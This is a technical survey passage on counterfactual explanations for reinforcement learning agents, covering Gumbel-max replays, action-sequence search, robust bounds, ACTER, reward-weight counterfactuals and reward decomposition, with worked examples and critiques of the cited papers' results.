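Data can't determine which causal model is correct, so Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, looked for one whose answers are at least reasonable. In their example of an unreasonable answer, an action has four possible outcomes, and the second occurred. Another action would have kept the probability of the second outcome at 25% and lowered the probability of the third from 30% to 25%. Yet a causal model that fits all the probabilities can imply that the third outcome would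 certainly have occurred if the other action had been taken.

They rule this out with a condition called counterfactual stability. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$ under the action taken and $p'_i$ its probability under the alternative. If outcome $i$ occurred, the alternative could have produced a different outcome $j$ only if

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

In words, the alternative action must have raised the probability of $j$ relative to that of $i$.

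The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It adds a random number $g_s$ to the logarithm of each possible next state's probability, and the state with the highest total occurs:

$$s_{t+1} = \arg\max_s \left[\log P(s \mid s_t, a_t) + g_s\right]$$

The numbers $g_s$ are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, which makes each state occur with its given probability. To replay the episode under another action, one keeps these numbers and changes only the probabilities.

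In the example, action $a$ causes a crash if the random number for "crash" exceeds the one for "safe" by more than $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. Action $b$ causes a crash only if the difference is more than $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$. The difference is above 0.85 with probability 0.3 and above 2.20 with probability 0.1. Since $a$ led to a crash, the difference must have been above 0.85, so the probability that $b$ would also have led to a crash is $0.1/0.3 = 1/3$.

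That is the highest value the data allow, so for this question the Gumbel-max model gives the estimate least favourable to $b$. When there are only two outcomes, this follows from stability alone. Since $b$ makes safety more likely, any situation that is safe with $a$ must also be safe with $b$, so all 10 crashes with $b$ must be among the 30 with $a$. Real roads may not behave like this. If $a$ is overtaking and $b$ is braking, a tailgating driver mainly endangers the car that brakes, so a situation could be safe with $a$ but not with $b$.

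Oberst and Sontag tested the model on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They trained a treatment policy on 1,000 recorded cases from which they had removed the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status. This policy scored higher on standard estimates than the one that had produced the records, but it performed much worse in the simulator. The counterfactual replays overestimated the policy just as much on average, but they could be checked patient by patient. In about 10% of cases, the patient had died and the replay predicted that the new policy would most likely have saved them. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, a danger the learned model could not detect.

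The replay for that patient was false because a variable was missing, not because of the choice of noise. It was still useful because it identified a case that a doctor could check against the chart. Using such replays to find cases for review is more defensible than using them to settle what would have happened.

### The best sequence with at most $k$ changes

A failure may have several causes spread over many steps. In 2021, Tsirtsis and colleagues used the Gumbel-max model to search for the sequence of actions that would have brought the highest total reward in a recorded episode while differing from the recorded actions in at most $k$ steps. The limit keeps the list of changes short enough to learn from.

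Trying every sequence quickly becomes expensive. With 20 steps, 11 possible actions and up to three changes, there are about 1.16 million. Dynamic programming avoids this by starting at the end of the episode and working backwards. Let $h(s, r, c)$ be the highest expected reward from state $s$ with $r$ steps and $c$ changes left, and let $a_t$ be the recorded action at that step. Then

$$h(s,r,c) = \max\Big\{R(s,a_t) + \sum_{s'} \tilde P_t(s' \mid s,a_t)\,h(s',r-1,c),\;\; \max_{a \neq a_t}\Big[R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \tilde P_t(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c-1)\Big]\Big\}$$

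The term before the comma keeps the recorded action, and the term after it uses one change to switch to the best alternative. The probabilities $\tilde P_t$ come from the replay, so they already account for what happened at step $t$. The computation grows in proportion to $n^2mTk$ for $n$ states, $m$ actions, $T$ steps and $k$ allowed changes. With five states, that is 16,500 units of computation instead of a search through a million sequences.

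The recorded episode usually reveals only part of the noise, so different replays can favour different changes. The algorithm therefore returns a policy that picks the best action for each way the replay may unfold, and users can sample explanations from it. In simulated problems with a lot of randomness, the number of distinct explanations rose steeply with $k$, which is a reason to keep $k$ small.

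Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to 73 patients who had received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was the theme of each weekly session. Changing the theme of up to three sessions would have improved the outcome only modestly for most patients, but the expected improvement exceeded 3% for 20% of patients and was 9.5% for one. That patient's changes mostly replaced sessions on restructuring negative thoughts with sessions on becoming more active, around the time the patient began to get worse. A psychologist involved in the original trial found these changes sensible, because restructuring thoughts is very hard for a severely depressed patient.

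The decisions in this test came from human therapists, but the method works on any recorded sequence of actions. It can mislead about both people and agents. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that a sequence can look suboptimal in retrospect even though an optimal policy chose it. If the penalty for slipping in the grid world with keys and ice rises from 50 to 100, the dry route becomes the right choice, with an expected 13 points against 12 for crossing the ice. But in an episode where the noise would not have made the agent slip, crossing the ice would have earned 17. The explanation would show crossing the ice as the better choice, and a developer who retrained the agent to do so would make it worse.

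### Blood pressure is not a category

Dynamic programming fails when states vary continuously, as vital signs do, because almost every sequence of actions leads to a different state. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* that finding the best alternative sequence of actions is then NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

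They replace the Gumbel-max model with one in which each transition reveals its noise exactly. In their experiments it has the form

$$s_{t+1} = h(s_t,a_t) + \phi(s_t,a_t)\,u_t$$

where one neural network, $h$, predicts the next state and another, $\phi$, predicts how widely it varies. Suppose the networks predicted a value of 6 with a spread of 2, and the patient's value was 7. The noise was then 0.5. If they predict 4 with a spread of 1 for a different dose, the value under that dose would have been 4.5. The replay has no randomness left, so each sequence has a single outcome.

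The search through the sequences uses A*, an algorithm that explores the most promising branches first. A* needs an upper limit on the reward still obtainable from each state. This limit is derived by assuming that similar patients who get the same treatment under the same noise develop similarly. With it, A* is guaranteed to find the best sequence, though in the worst case it takes as long as trying them all. For 12 steps and three changes, the search took as much work as checking about 7,400 of the more than 3 million sequences.

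The data came from 15,992 intensive-care patients with sepsis, whose doctors had chosen among 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. With up to three of these choices changed, the median patient's cumulative organ-failure score would have been only 5% better. The improvement would have been at least 15% for 176 patients, and Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez suggest that experts review these cases.

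They also prove that any two causal models give the same counterfactuals if they fit the same transition probabilities and if, in both, separate noise drives each vital sign through a reversible function. This helps only someone who already accepts that the body works this way. The method also assumes that nothing unrecorded affected both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. If doctors gave more drugs to patients who looked worse in ways the records don't show, the model would underestimate how well the drugs work.

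### Bounds instead of a single answer

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) computes the full range of answers across all possible causal models instead of searching for the right one. It treats each value of the noise as a complete rule that assigns a next state to every combination of state and action. Each causal model is then a probability distribution over these rules. The therapy problem, with its five states and 11 actions, would have more than $10^{38}$ rules, which makes a direct search for the highest and lowest answers impractical. Lally and colleagues prove that simple formulas give these limits exactly.

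Without assumptions, the limits are often too wide to be useful, so Lally and colleagues add counterfactual stability and a condition they call counterfactual monotonicity. Under monotonicity, seeing an outcome can't make it less likely in the replay, and a possible outcome that did not occur can't become more likely.

The Gumbel-max model can violate the second part of this condition. In the paper's example, an agent moved to state 1 when it could have moved to any of three states. From a different starting point, it would normally have a 40% chance of reaching state 0 and a 60% chance of reaching state 2, and could not reach state 1. After the observed move, the Gumbel-max model changes these probabilities to 35% and 65%. The data alone are consistent with anything from 0 to 100% for each, and the two added conditions fix them at the original 40% and 60%.

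For the crash, the conditions narrow the range from [0, 1/3] to [1/10, 1/3]. The result is still a range because Lally and colleagues apply stability only to the outcome that occurred. Extending stability to the outcomes that might have occurred would give exactly 1/3, as in the Gumbel-max model.

One method finds better actions by computing the policy with the highest reward under the least favourable causal model. The table shows some results from comparing this policy with the one that is best under the Gumbel-max model, on five test problems with 100 random episodes in each.

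| Problem | Worst-case reward, policy from bounds | Worst-case reward, Gumbel-max policy | Average width of the range for one transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, little randomness | 346 | 304 | 0.08 |
| Grid world, much randomness | −81 | −230 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Lake | 37 | 3 | 0.31 |
| Simulated sepsis | 1,660 | −85 | 0.14 |

The policy from the bounds was certain to have the best worst case, since that is what it maximises. The sizes of the gaps are more informative, because they show how much a recommendation can depend on the unverifiable choice of noise. The bounds are also wide. In the more random grid world, they span more than half the range from 0 to 1 for the probability of a typical transition in the replay, even with both conditions in place.

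A cautious search tends to return the actions the agent already took, because only repeating the recorded action in the recorded state has a certain outcome. It returns a different action only when that action guarantees an improvement. For one sepsis episode that ended badly, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average. The bounds may be less useful for learning what would probably have helped than for assigning blame.

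These bounds treat the 30% and 10% as known, but in practice they are estimates. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, October 2026) extends the formulas to transition probabilities known only within limits. If the data put the risk of $a$ between 25% and 35% and that of $b$ between 5% and 15%, then without further assumptions the chance that $b$ would have crashed in this episode lies between 0 and 60%, almost twice as wide as the earlier range. More data can remove this additional uncertainty, but not the uncertainty that comes from the causal model.

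The 2026 paper also looks for the smallest set of changed actions that would have achieved a given expected reward under every transition model and every causal model that remains possible. This resembles the search by Tsirtsis and colleagues for a few decisive changes, but it guarantees the result instead of assuming a particular kind of noise. For a sepsis patient, changing one dose might have been enough under the best estimate, while guaranteeing the result would require changing two.

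### ACTER: replaying the episode in a simulator

A developer with a simulator doesn't need to infer the noise, because the program can record every chance event and replay it. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) relies on this. A user or developer defines failure as a property of the state, such as a collision. ACTER then goes back a fixed number of actions and searches for a different sequence that avoids the failure. It tries to change an outcome, whereas RACCER searches for a state in which the agent would choose differently.

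It judges each sequence by five properties.

| Property | What it measures | Role in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whether the sequence avoids the failure in the actual episode, with the same chance events | Required |
| Proximity | The average size of the changes to the actions | As small as possible |
| Sparsity | The number of actions changed | As small as possible |
| Stochastic uncertainty | The probability of avoiding the failure when the chance events vary | As high as possible, despite the name |
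| Recency | How far back the changes lie | As recent as possible |

The printed formula for recency has no term for a change's position, so it penalizes an early change as much as a late one. Gajcin and Dusparic probably meant to multiply each change by its distance from the failure. With five actions, the penalty would then be 1/15 for changing the last action and 5/15 for changing the first.

The search uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm similar to the one in RACCER-Advance. It starts from random variations of the original sequence and returns the valid sequences for which no other sequence scores better on every remaining property. Among equally good sequences, it prefers those whose scores differ most from the rest.

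The result is a set of answers with different strengths. One driver might prefer to avoid a crash by slowing down, and another by changing lanes. A user can also choose between changing one action, which often prevents the failure, and changing three, which nearly always does.

Validity is useful for explaining a past failure, and stochastic uncertainty for preventing future ones. Suppose a car would have escaped a collision by swerving left, where the lane happened to be empty, but the same swerve works only 40% of the time in varied traffic. The swerve is a correct answer for someone investigating this crash but poor advice for someone trying to improve the agent's driving. ACTER reports both numbers, but its search keeps only actions that would have prevented the failure in the original episode. If braking earlier would prevent such crashes in 95% of conditions but not in this episode,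 because a truck was close behind, the search discards it.

Replaying an episode in a simulator with the same random events also requires the programmer to choose one of many possible causal models. The other cars could repeat their recorded movements, or they could follow the same driving rules and react to the agent's new actions. Another driver would brake in response to the agent cutting in only in the second kind of replay.

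Gajcin and Dusparic tested ACTER on 247 highway collisions and on 62 simulated tomato plants that had died. For comparison, they used five methods that each pick one important moment in an episode, such as the one where the agent's Q-values differ most, and tried random alternative actions at that moment.

| | Highway, best other method | Highway, ACTER | Farm, best other method | Farm, ACTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
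| Failures with an answer | 53% | 89% | 92% | 100% |
| Probability of avoiding failure under varied conditions | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Share of actions changed | 20% | 30% | 10% | 42% |
| Answers per failure | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

ACTER's answers change more actions than the other methods' answers do, mainly because the other methods could change only one. On the highway, there are five possible actions and ACTER looks back five steps, so there are only 3,125 possible sequences. Trying them all would have shown whether the remaining 11% of collisions were avoidable.

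The table's zeros for the farm may be an error. They would mean that the sequences saved the plant only in the weather of the actual episode. But Gajcin and Dusparic explain that the plant usually died because the agent failed to harvest it in time, and harvesting sooner should work in most weather. They also describe ACTER as the best method on this measure in both environments. In their user study, participants rated the sequences as more useful than simpler explanations but were no better at correcting failures.

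### Continuous actions

An insulin pump doesn't choose from a short list of actions, so counting changed actions reveals little about how far a new treatment departs from the old one. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance between the original actions $a_i$ and the new ones $a'_i$ as

$$D = \sum_i \frac{|a_i - a'_i|}{|a_i| + \delta}$$

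where $\delta$ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Each change counts in proportion to the original dose. Raising a dose from 0.02 to 0.03 units costs about 0.5, while raising one from 0.20 to 0.21 costs about 0.05. If the original dose was zero, the cost depends almost entirely on $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.01$, going from 0 to 0.03 costs 3, as much as quadrupling a large dose.

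Dong and colleagues look for a trajectory with a higher total reward than the original and the smallest possible distance from it. They train a second policy by reinforcement learning, using an existing algorithm called TD3, and reduce its reward at the end of each trajectory by the distance from the original. Once trained, this policy can produce alternatives for many recorded trajectories without a separate search for each one. A user can also require a fixed action in certain states, such as injecting 0.03 units whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL.

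They tested the method on one-hour trajectories in a type 1 diabetes simulator and on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The table shows how often the method found at least one trajectory with a higher reward in Lunar Lander.

| | Original policy, run again | New policy, free choice | New policy, engines off in some states |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level of gravity | 61% | 81% | 31% |
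| Three levels of gravity | 50% | 82% | 42% |

They also checked whether the gain in reward over the rerun original policy outweighed any increase in distance. When actions could be chosen freely, the gain outweighed the increase for 67% of the diabetes trajectories with one simulated patient and 86% with several. In Lunar Lander, it did so for 38% with one level of gravity and 94% with three. The test sets had only 18 trajectories for diabetes and 12 for Lunar Lander. They compared their method only with the original policy, and not with ACTER, which also accepts continuous actions.

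This method starts each new trajectory from the recorded state but draws new chance events instead of repeating the original ones. In the diabetes tests, a success meant that at least one of ten attempts beat the original. If an unchanged treatment had a 30% chance of doing better on any new attempt, it would succeed at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time. Rerunning the original policy provides a partial check, and its 61% success rate in Lunar Lander shows that the standard for success is easy to meet. The method is good at finding treatments that resemble the old one and tend to work better, but it can't show that a different dose would have helped the patient in the recorded hour.

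### Keeping the noise in a learned simulator

Many environments have no simulator that records its own chance events. *Look Back*, published in November 2026, recovers them from a diffusion model that draws the next screen of a game from random noise, guided by the current screen and the action. If the model adds no further randomness on the way, it can also run in reverse:

1. Start from the screen that actually followed and run the model backwards with the recorded action, which gives the noise that would have produced this screen.
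2. Change the action from "stand" to "jump", for example.
3. Run the model forwards from the same noise.

In the dinosaur game, cacti and birds appear at random, whatever the player does. When an ordinary diffusion model predicts the result of a jump, it may generate different obstacles from those that actually appeared. Reusing the noise cut the error in the obstacles from 9.57 to 2.34, and the dinosaur still performed the new action almost every time.

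Agents trained with these replays hit 3.8% of obstacles on average, compared with 7.9% for agents trained with fresh predictions from the ordinary model, whose results varied widely between training runs. The paper also proves that editing a recorded future can be easier to learn than predicting a new one if the effects of actions are simpler than the environment's own behaviour. For example, when the recording already contains the traffic, the model only has to predict what the agent's own car would have done.

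This is compatible with the proof in *Counterfactual World Models* that a model trained only on what happened cannot by itself replay the same chance events under another action. The reversed diffusion model uses one of the many causal models that fit the data. Any of them will do for training. *Look Back* proves that the choice doesn't change the average direction of learning, because errors about individual episodes cancel out. They can't cancel out in an explanation of a single crash. The choice hardly matters in the dinosaur game, because everyone agrees that the same cactus would have appeared. But when other drivers respond to the agent, a sharp and convincing video of the avoided crash could come from any row of the table with the 100 situations.

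## What would change if the agent were rewarded for different things?

A changed state, action or starting place leaves the agent's reward function as it was. But developers often choose reward weights by guesswork and may want to know how far a decision depends on them. Suppose an agent can reach its goal in 6 steps, going through 2 wet cells, or in 9 steps on dry ground. Each step costs 1 point, and each wet cell costs a further $w$ points. The agent takes the wet route as long as

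$$6 + 2w < 9$$

which means as long as $w$ is below 1.5. If a wet cell currently costs 1, the counterfactual is "the agent would have gone around if a wet cell had cost more than 1.5".

It is equally correct to say that the agent would go around if the wet-cell penalty stayed at 1 and the step penalty fell below two thirds of a point. This is a smaller change in points (0.33 against 0.5), but the same size as a ratio, since one penalty is divided by 1.5 and the other is multiplied by it. Only the ratio between the penalties affects the agent's choice, so it is clearer to say that the agent would go around if the penalty for a wet cell were more than one and a half times the penalty for a step.

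Explanations that contrast objectives are rare. Gajcin and Dusparic list only three such works in their overview of notable methods for explaining agents.

### A policy that takes the weights as input

The calculation is easy because we know both routes, but a trained agent's network has no setting for the water penalty. The reward weights shaped its training, and changing them afterwards doesn't affect how it acts.

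One solution is to train a policy that receives the weights along with the state. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes such a policy as $\pi(a \mid s, \mathbf{w})$, where $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of weights. Training covers many settings of the weights, so a user can later change them and watch the agent behave differently. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) used such a policy for simulated robots with two objectives each. The policy's returns show how much of one objective the agent gives up for the other.

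| Weights on the two objectives | Swimmer, speed | Swimmer, energy saving | Ant, distance along x | Ant, distance along y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 51 | 149 | 1,008 | 2,428 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 130 | 141 | 2,066 | 1,940 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 233 | 73 | 2,423 | 1,250 |

Between the first row and the second, the swimming robot's speed score more than doubles while it uses little extra energy. The next increase in speed halves its score for saving energy. For a single decision, one could hold the state fixed and vary the reward weights until the action changes, which takes only one pass through the network per setting. The result would apply only to this network, though, and an agent trained for a single setting might switch actions at a different point.

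Rajapakse and colleagues looked for the behaviours that produce the trade-off, which can't be identified from the returns. They recorded 25 episodes for each weight setting, cut them into overlapping 20-step pieces and grouped similar pieces into clusters. They then trained a small policy to imitate all the recordings, and another for each cluster with that cluster left out. For HalfCheetah, a running robot, with speed and energy saving weighted equally, the policy trained on all the recordings scored 1,781 for speed and 2,129 for energy saving. With one of the clusters left out, the scores were 2,387 and 1,813. Video showed that this cluster consisted of short, slow hops, which fits the higher speed and lower energy saving without it.

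The counterfactual here is an agent with the same reward weights that never learned from slow hops. However, imitation adds its own errors. With a weight of 0.25 on speed, the policy that imitated all the swimmer's recordings scored 36% higher on speed than the original agent. Leaving out a cluster changed the imitator's score by at most 28%, so some of the apparent effects of clusters may come from the training process. Each cluster also needs its own training run.

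### Retraining with different weights

Most agents don't accept reward weights as input, so the only way to see the effect of a new weight is to train another agent. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gajcin, Nair and colleagues, 2021) did this for a simulated car that has to merge into the right-hand lane, where another car is already driving. The reward combines five features, including closeness to the other car and progress along the road. A baseline agent with a weight of 0 on progress slows down and merges behind the other car. Gajcin and colleagues then trained agents with higher weights on progress.

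Training involves chance, so even two agents trained with identical reward weights disagreed 1,843 to 2,910 times in 1,000 episodes. A reader given only a list of disagreements would therefore attribute many of them to the weights when they were due to chance or to one agent having learned the task less well.

To filter these out, Gajcin and colleagues let both agents continue separately for ten steps from each disagreement. They count the disagreement as a difference in preferences only if it meets three conditions:

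- Both agents are confident in their choice. The probability of the top action, calculated from the Q-values with the softmax function and averaged over the two agents, must exceed 0.8.
- Both rate the starting state about equally. After rescaling to a range from 0 to 1, their values may differ by at most 0.1.
- Each rates the state it reaches about as highly as the other rates its own, again to within 0.1.

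If one agent ends up much less satisfied by its own standards, the method treats the disagreement as a difference in ability.

| Weight on progress | Disagreements with the baseline agent | Of these, due to preferences | Disagreements with an agent trained on the same weights | Of these, due to preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 | 2,910 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 | 1,843 | 0 |
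| 4 | 2,756 | 927 | 2,000 | 0 |

The filter also showed no differences in preference between a fully trained agent and one that had barely trained. The agents' driving supports these results. With a weight of 1 on progress, the car still merged behind the other car, but with 2 or more it sped up and merged in front. The behavior therefore changes at a weight between 1 and 2, and finding that point more precisely would take more training runs.

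The filter seems good at avoiding false alarms, but its counts are hard to interpret. They rise from 182 to 927 between weights of 2 and 4, although the car merges in front in all these cases. The confidence condition also depends on the scale of the rewards, like the softmax in RACCER. The final explanation is a list of features whose values differ significantly after the two agents diverge. In the published example, the cautious agent prefers smaller values of x, y, heading and speed and a larger steering angle. A developer might work out from this that the agent hangs back, but most passengers would not, and Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations with people.

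### Reward decomposition

A cheaper approach keeps one agent and splits its Q-values into parts. Rajapakse and colleagues name reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed for explaining agents in 2019, as one of the main existing ways to explain agents with several objectives. If the reward is a sum of components $c$, such as steps and water, then the expected return is a sum too:

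$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_c Q^\pi_c(s,a)$$

During training, the agent learns a separate value for each reward component and picks the action with the highest total. The user sees these values side by side. In the grid world with keys and ice, going right is worth 20 for the lock, −3 for steps and −2.5 for the ice, while going down is worth 20, −7 and 0.

We can use the same numbers to estimate the effect of different weights without retraining, if the agent's policy after the first action stays the same. Crossing the ice saves 4 points but incurs 5% of the penalty, so the choice flips at a penalty of 80. Each component is calculated for the agent's current policy, which may change with the weights. This can make the estimate wrong for the wet and dry routes. Suppose the agent is made to take one step along the dry route, which it can undo by stepping back.

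| Cost of a wet cell | First step | What the agent does next | Steps | Water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Towards the water | Continues | −6 | −2 | −8 |
| 1 | Along the dry route | Continues | −9 | 0 | −9 |
| 0.4 | Towards the water | Continues | −6 | −0.8 | −6.8 |
| 0.4 | Along the dry route | Turns back and goes through the water | −8 | −0.8 | −8.8 |

When the penalty for a wet cell is 1, the components correctly show that the choice flips at a penalty of 1.5, because the wet route saves three steps but crosses two wet cells. When the penalty is 0.4, the agent turns back after the forced step because doing so loses less reward than finishing the dry route. Both rows then contain the same amount of water, so the decomposition suggests that water doesn't affect the decision and that no increase in the penalty would change it. In fact, the choice still flips at 1.5.

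Reward decomposition is reliable for explaining what the current agent expects from each action, but less reliable for predicting what a differently rewarded agent would do. It also requires a reward that someone has already split into meaningful parts, so it can't be used on an agent that receives only a game's score. Amitai and colleagues later showed people reward components alongside COViz's alternative trajectories.

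### The smallest change that earns a given return

Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, keep the reward function and ask for a different amount of reward. Their method, COUNTERPOL, looks for the policy closest to the agent's own that earns a chosen return, which may be higher or lower than the present one. It minimises

$$|J_\pi - R_{\text{target}}| + k\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$$

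Here $J_\pi$ is the average return of the new policy, $\pi_0$ is the original policy, and $k$ sets the balance between the two terms. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ. The formula has the same structure as the one Wachter and colleagues used for classifiers, with a policy in place of an input.

The penalty often keeps the policy from moving far enough to reach the target. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore replace $\pi_0$ with the current policy after a fixed number of updates, usually ten. This lets the method reach its targets, but the penalty now limits how far the policy moves between replacements instead of its total distance from the original. As a result, the final policy may not be the closest one to the original, which the method was meant to find.

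The number of updates suggests the route can be long. The table shows the averages for three agents of different ability in CartPole, a game of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

| Original return | Updates to reach 50 | Updates to reach 250 | Updates to reach 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 236 | 278 | 10 | 303 |
| 368 | 108 | 1,340 | 69 |
| 500 | 833 | 721 | 557 |

Every final policy came within 10 points of its target. Deshmukh and colleagues see a trend towards fewer updates when the target is close to the starting value, but the second row is a clear exception, since getting from 368 to 250 took about twelve times as many updates as getting from 368 to 50.

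Deshmukh and colleagues also prove that, when the target is the highest possible return, COUNTERPOL is equivalent to trust-region training, a widely used family of methods that limits how much a policy changes in each update. Asking how the agent could be as good as possible therefore amounts to continuing its training. The result serves as an explanation because a person can compare the old and new policies. A half-trained agent for landing a spacecraft, with an average return of 50, dropped quickly halfway down and landed near the right-hand flag. The version with a target of 100 descended evenly and landed between the flags, and the version with a target of 0 fell almost freely and landed outside them. The researchers found these differences by watching the recordings themselves and didn't test whether other people would notice them.

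A target return also doesn't specify how the agent should gain or lose points. In the grid world, an agent could lose a point by wasting a step or by crossing the ice less often, which are very different habits. Rachum and colleagues propose replacing the target return with a target level of a specific behaviour, such as how often the agent crosses ice. One could then ask for the smallest change that would halve the crossings. They note that several changes may still be equally small, and they have not implemented the idea.

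### What people infer about the reward

The agent takes the wet route at any water cost from 0 to 1.5, so someone who watches it learns only that the cost is in this range. That may not be enough to predict what the agent will do on another map. If avoiding each wet cell there took one extra step, an agent with a water cost of 0.4 would go through the water, while one with a cost of 1.2 would go around.

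The same uncertainty affects programs that infer weights. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) estimates a vehicle's weights by comparing the outcome of the action it chose with the outcomes of hypothetical actions. The method then uses these weights to reason about what the vehicle would have done in other circumstances. If several sets of weights fit the observed choice, the answer depends on which set the program selects.

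An agent can narrow the range of rewards that a person thinks it might have by choosing which situations to demonstrate. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) gives the example of a delivery robot that loses 1 point for each action and 3 for driving through mud. First the robot takes two extra actions to avoid mud, which shows that the penalty for mud is at least 2 points. But a person might now think that the robot will avoid mud however long the detour. The robot then reaches a place where avoiding the mud would take four extra actions, and it drives straight through, so the penalty must be between 2 and 4 points. The second demonstration is informative because it contradicts what the person probably expected.

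Mathematically, each demonstration rules out some weights. If $\mu$ lists how much of each feature the robot's route contains on average and $\mu'$ does the same for an alternative, the weights $\mathbf{w}$ must satisfy

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot (\mu - \mu') \geq 0$$

because otherwise the robot would have done better with the alternative. For the wet and dry routes, with weights of −1 for steps and $-w$ for wet cells, this gives $3 - 2w \geq 0$, the same limit of 1.5 as before. The weights that survive all the comparisons form what Lee and colleagues call a behavior equivalence class.

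How much a demonstration teaches depends on the alternatives a person compares it with. The standard method changes one action and then lets the robot follow its own policy. As with COViz's forced actions, the robot may return at once to its old plan. One such alternative for the delivery robot first avoids the mud and then drives through it, which wouldn't be the best route under any weights. Lee and colleagues think it more likely that a person imagines a complete route that makes sense for a robot with somewhat different weights. Their program works as follows:

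1. Start with a range of weights that the person might believe in.
2. Draw several sets of weights from this range and calculate the route that a robot with each set would take.
3. For every available demonstration, calculate how much of the range these comparisons would rule out.
4. Show the demonstration that rules out the most, narrow the range and repeat.

Telling people only the reward weights leaves them to work out the best route themselves, which is hard. A study by Sukkerd and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, suggests that people understand a policy better when demonstrations accompany the weights.

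They tested their program online with 216 participants, 54 in each of four groups, and excluded four as outliers. Participants learned about three small games: the delivery robot, a floor with two kinds of tiles that carry a penalty, and a robot that can pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for moving. They knew which features mattered but had to infer the weights from five to seven demonstrations per game. Then they predicted the robot's best route in six new situations per game. The new program chose the demonstrations for half the participants, and the standard method chose them for the other half. In each half, one group learned about the features gradually.

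| Difficulty of the test | Correct, standard method | Correct, expected routes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 83% |
| Hard | 37% | 44% |

The differences at both levels were statistically significant, though barely so for the hard tests (p = 0.048). Overall, the choice of method made no significant difference. Participants who saw the new demonstrations also reported more mental effort and took longer on each test.

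The group that saw demonstrations chosen by expected routes, without the gradual introduction of features, probably accounts for the loss on easy tests. It got 75% of them right, while the other three groups got between 88% and 91%. Lee and colleagues had deliberately chosen less informative demonstrations for the lower-scoring group in two of the games, so that every group would see the same number of demonstrations. The lower score may be due more to this adjustment, or to an abrupt start, than to reasoning from a person's expectations.

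The evidence is stronger that the program can predict which tests people will find hard. It rated a test as harder when fewer of the weights a person might still believe in led to the correct route. Participants correctly answered 86% of the tests rated easy, 71% of those rated medium and 40% of those rated hard. A developer could use this rating to find situations where an agent is likely to surprise people, even without using the program to choose demonstrations.

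### Explaining a learned reward function

In the cases so far, someone has written down the reward function, but its effects are uncertain. For many tasks nobody can write it down, so developers train a neural network to infer it from demonstrations or people's judgements, and can then no longer tell what the agent will be rewarded for. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) therefore vary the behaviour and look at how the reward changes.

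Each explanation shows two short trajectories that start in the same state, and the average reward per step that the network assigns to each. For example, a car that drives straight receives 4, but would have received 2 if it had swerved towards the next lane. The viewer might conclude that the network penalises either swerving or getting close to the other lane, and would need more pairs to tell which.

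There are countless such pairs, so Wehner and colleagues score them on six criteria taken from research on explanation. They rescale each score to between 0 and 1, multiply it by a weight and add the results to get a total quality value. The last column shows the set of weights that was most useful in their later test, out of 30 random sets.

| Criterion | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
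| Validity | The difference between the two average rewards, in either direction | 0.98 |
| Proximity | How similar the states and actions in the two trajectories are | 0.98 |
| Diversity | How much the pair differs from earlier pairs in length, starting time and direction | 0.58 |
| State importance | Whether the policy strongly prefers some actions in the starting state | 0.53 |
| Realisticness | The average reward of the counterfactual minus that of the original | 0.30 |
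| Sparsity | How short the two trajectories are | 0.85 |

Some of these criteria don't do quite what their names suggest. The printed formula for state importance is the entropy of the policy, which is highest when the agent is undecided. Maximising it would select the opposite of what Wehner and colleagues describe. Realisticness is higher for counterfactuals that earn more than the original. Together with validity, it favours pairs in which the agent missed an opportunity over pairs in which it avoided a mistake. Averaging the reward also gives short trajectories an advantage, even without the sparsity criterion. If a rescue earns 10 points and nothing else earns any, the average is 5 over two steps but 1 over ten.

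Wehner and colleagues compare two ways of finding good pairs. The first is a Monte Carlo tree search like RACCER's, except that every node is a partial trajectory and one of the available actions is to stop. It completes each candidate with random actions and scores the resulting pair. After ten rounds, it chooses the most promising next action and continues from there. It ignores actions that the policy gives a probability of 0.3% or less.

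The simpler method, "deviate and continue", draws actions from the agent's policy until one leads to a state different from the original. After three deviations, it follows the policy, with a 55% chance of stopping at each step. Both methods try every starting point and keep the best pair. As a baseline, a third program picks the starting point and the actions at random.
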